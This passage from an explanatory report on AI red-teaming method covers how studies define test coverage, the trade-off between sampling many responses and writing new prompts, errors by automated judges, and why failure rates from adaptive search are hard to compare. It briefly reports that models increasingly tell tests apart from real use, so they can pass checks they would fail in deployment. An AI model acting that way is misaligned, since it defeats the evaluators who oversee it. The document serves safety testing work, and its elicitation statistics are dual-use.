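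These studies use "coverage" to mean different things:

| Study | Unit of coverage | Sign that a unit is covered | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Risk category, alone or combined with the ability tested | It has received a test | The failure rate in categories with few tests |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Risk category and prompt style | The search has found a working prompt | How many other prompts work |
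| Weidinger and colleagues | Assigned combination, or embedding cluster | It contains enough dialogues | Rules and groups that nobody assigned |

A search can cover all 12 of CART's risk categories with 12 tests, but STAR's approach needs thousands of dialogues. A claim of "full coverage" therefore means little unless the evaluator says what counts as covered.

### More prompts or more responses?

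A red team also has to decide how many times to try each prompt. Suppose it draws m prompts at random and samples k responses to each. If p is a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance of finding no failures is

P(no failures) = (E[(1 − p)ᵏ])ᵐ,

where E is the average over prompts. For a fixed total of m × k responses, this chance is lowest when k = 1. If 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, 1,000 different prompts will almost certainly include a failure, but 10 prompts with 100 responses each have only a 10% chance. If every prompt fails 1% of the time, the two plans are equally good.

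New prompts are therefore at least as good as repeats for finding any failure, provided they take no more effort. Repeats are useful when good prompts are hard to write, or when evaluators want to know whether a particular request can ever produce a harmful response.

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, studied the second question. They counted the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one response was unsafe. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

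| Method | Responses per request | Share with an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five prompt-search methods | 1 | 48% |
| Ordinary sampling | 16 | 49% |
| Ordinary sampling | 64 | 75% |
| Ordinary sampling | 1,024 | 98% |
| Diverse sampling | 16 | 71% |
| Diverse sampling | 64 | 97% |

Diverse sampling starts 1,024 short responses, repeatedly drops those that resemble others, and completes the rest. In timing tests on two other models, producing 64 responses this way took 8% to 29% as long as completing all 1,024. The prompt-search methods took longer than sampling, but the comparison favours sampling because it gives the model many more chances to fail on each request. The three prompt-search methods that the researchers retested with more responses also succeeded more often. Sampling more responses also leads to more false alarms from the judge, which could inflate the results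 for 1,024 responses.

Repeated sampling was less effective on Qwen3-32B, a larger model. Sampling 64 responses per request produced an unsafe one for 15% of requests, and sampling 1,024 raised that to only 56%. After a small change to every prompt, 64 samples produced an unsafe response for 99% of requests, and sampling once from each changed prompt did so for 64%. The best allocation for that model therefore included both new wording and repeated sampling. All these results come from open models much smaller than the leading chatbots.

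### What the search can't see

Thompson sampling can't choose a category that isn't on its list. Varying the tests within each category helps, as does reserving part of the budget for inputs outside the list. Comparing the tests with real complaints, as Weidinger and colleagues did, can show which categories are missing.

A listed category can also look safe because the model recognises the tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. An adaptive search would record a pass and move its effort to other categories. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a scenario with few trials as safe, because it is unexamined.

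Errors by an automated judge can steer adaptive testing toward safe answers. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 20% of safe answers about history, while the model's worst real failure rate is 5%, on medical questions. Thompson sampling will direct most of its tests to history questions. A quality-diversity search can also collect the judge's mistakes, because it keeps whichever response the judge rates most unsafe.

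Automated judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Samvelyan and colleagues found 81% agreement between GPT-4 and human reviewers on 100 examples, compared with 83% between humans. But human verdicts depend on who gives them. In STAR, annotators from the targeted demographic group judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of dialogues, compared with 41% for other annotators.

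For CART, six other language models reviewed 282 verdicts and agreed with the original pass-or-fail decision 98.9% of the time. This shows the verdicts are consistent, but the models could all miss the same errors. A stronger check would have people review a random selection of passes and failures from every category. Hajra and colleagues avoided using a judge to guide their search, partly so that it could find failures a judge would overlook.

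### Comparing models after an adaptive search

The number of failures a search finds depends heavily on which model writes the tests, and much less on which model judges them. Zhang and colleagues ran CART on one target, Kimi K2.6, with every pairing of seven test writers and seven judges. The failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%. With Gemini as the judge, it was 9.7% when Claude wrote the tests and 77.0% when GPT-5.5 did. The test writer accounted for 74% of the variation and the judge for 6%. The rest came from particular pairings or from chance, which can't be separated because each pairing was run only once.

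Running more tests doesn't remove these differences between judges. When GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, the failure rate averaged over the seven judges changed by only 0.1 percentage points between 225 and 285 tests. But the rates had settled anywhere from 27.7% to 77.0%, depending on the judge.

Even with the same test writer and judge, failure rates from adaptive search aren't comparable between models, because the search will concentrate on different categories for each one. Suppose model A fails half the tests in one of 12 categories and none in the others, while model B fails 20% of tests in every category. In a long adaptive search, the failure rate would be near 50% for A and 20% for B. With equal numbers of tests in each category, A would look much safer, with a failure rate of about 4% compared with 20% for B.

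Testing models on a fixed random sample alongside the adaptive search solves much of this problem. CART recommends using benchmark prompts both as a fixed test for repeatable comparisons and as starting points for the search. To learn how models behave in ordinary use, an evaluator can draw the fixed sample from real traffic and give it to every model.

In the three-region example, an evaluator with 1,000 tests might use 300 for a random sample and 700 for the search. The sample would give an estimate of the overall failure rate, while the search would find roughly 270 failures, nearly all from the rarest region. The evaluator should report the two results separately, because pooling them would give a failure rate of about 27% for a model that fails on 1.64% of real messages.

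The prompts the search finds are useful for checking whether a later version of the same model has improved. They are less suitable for comparing that model with a competitor, because the search selected them for making the original model fail.
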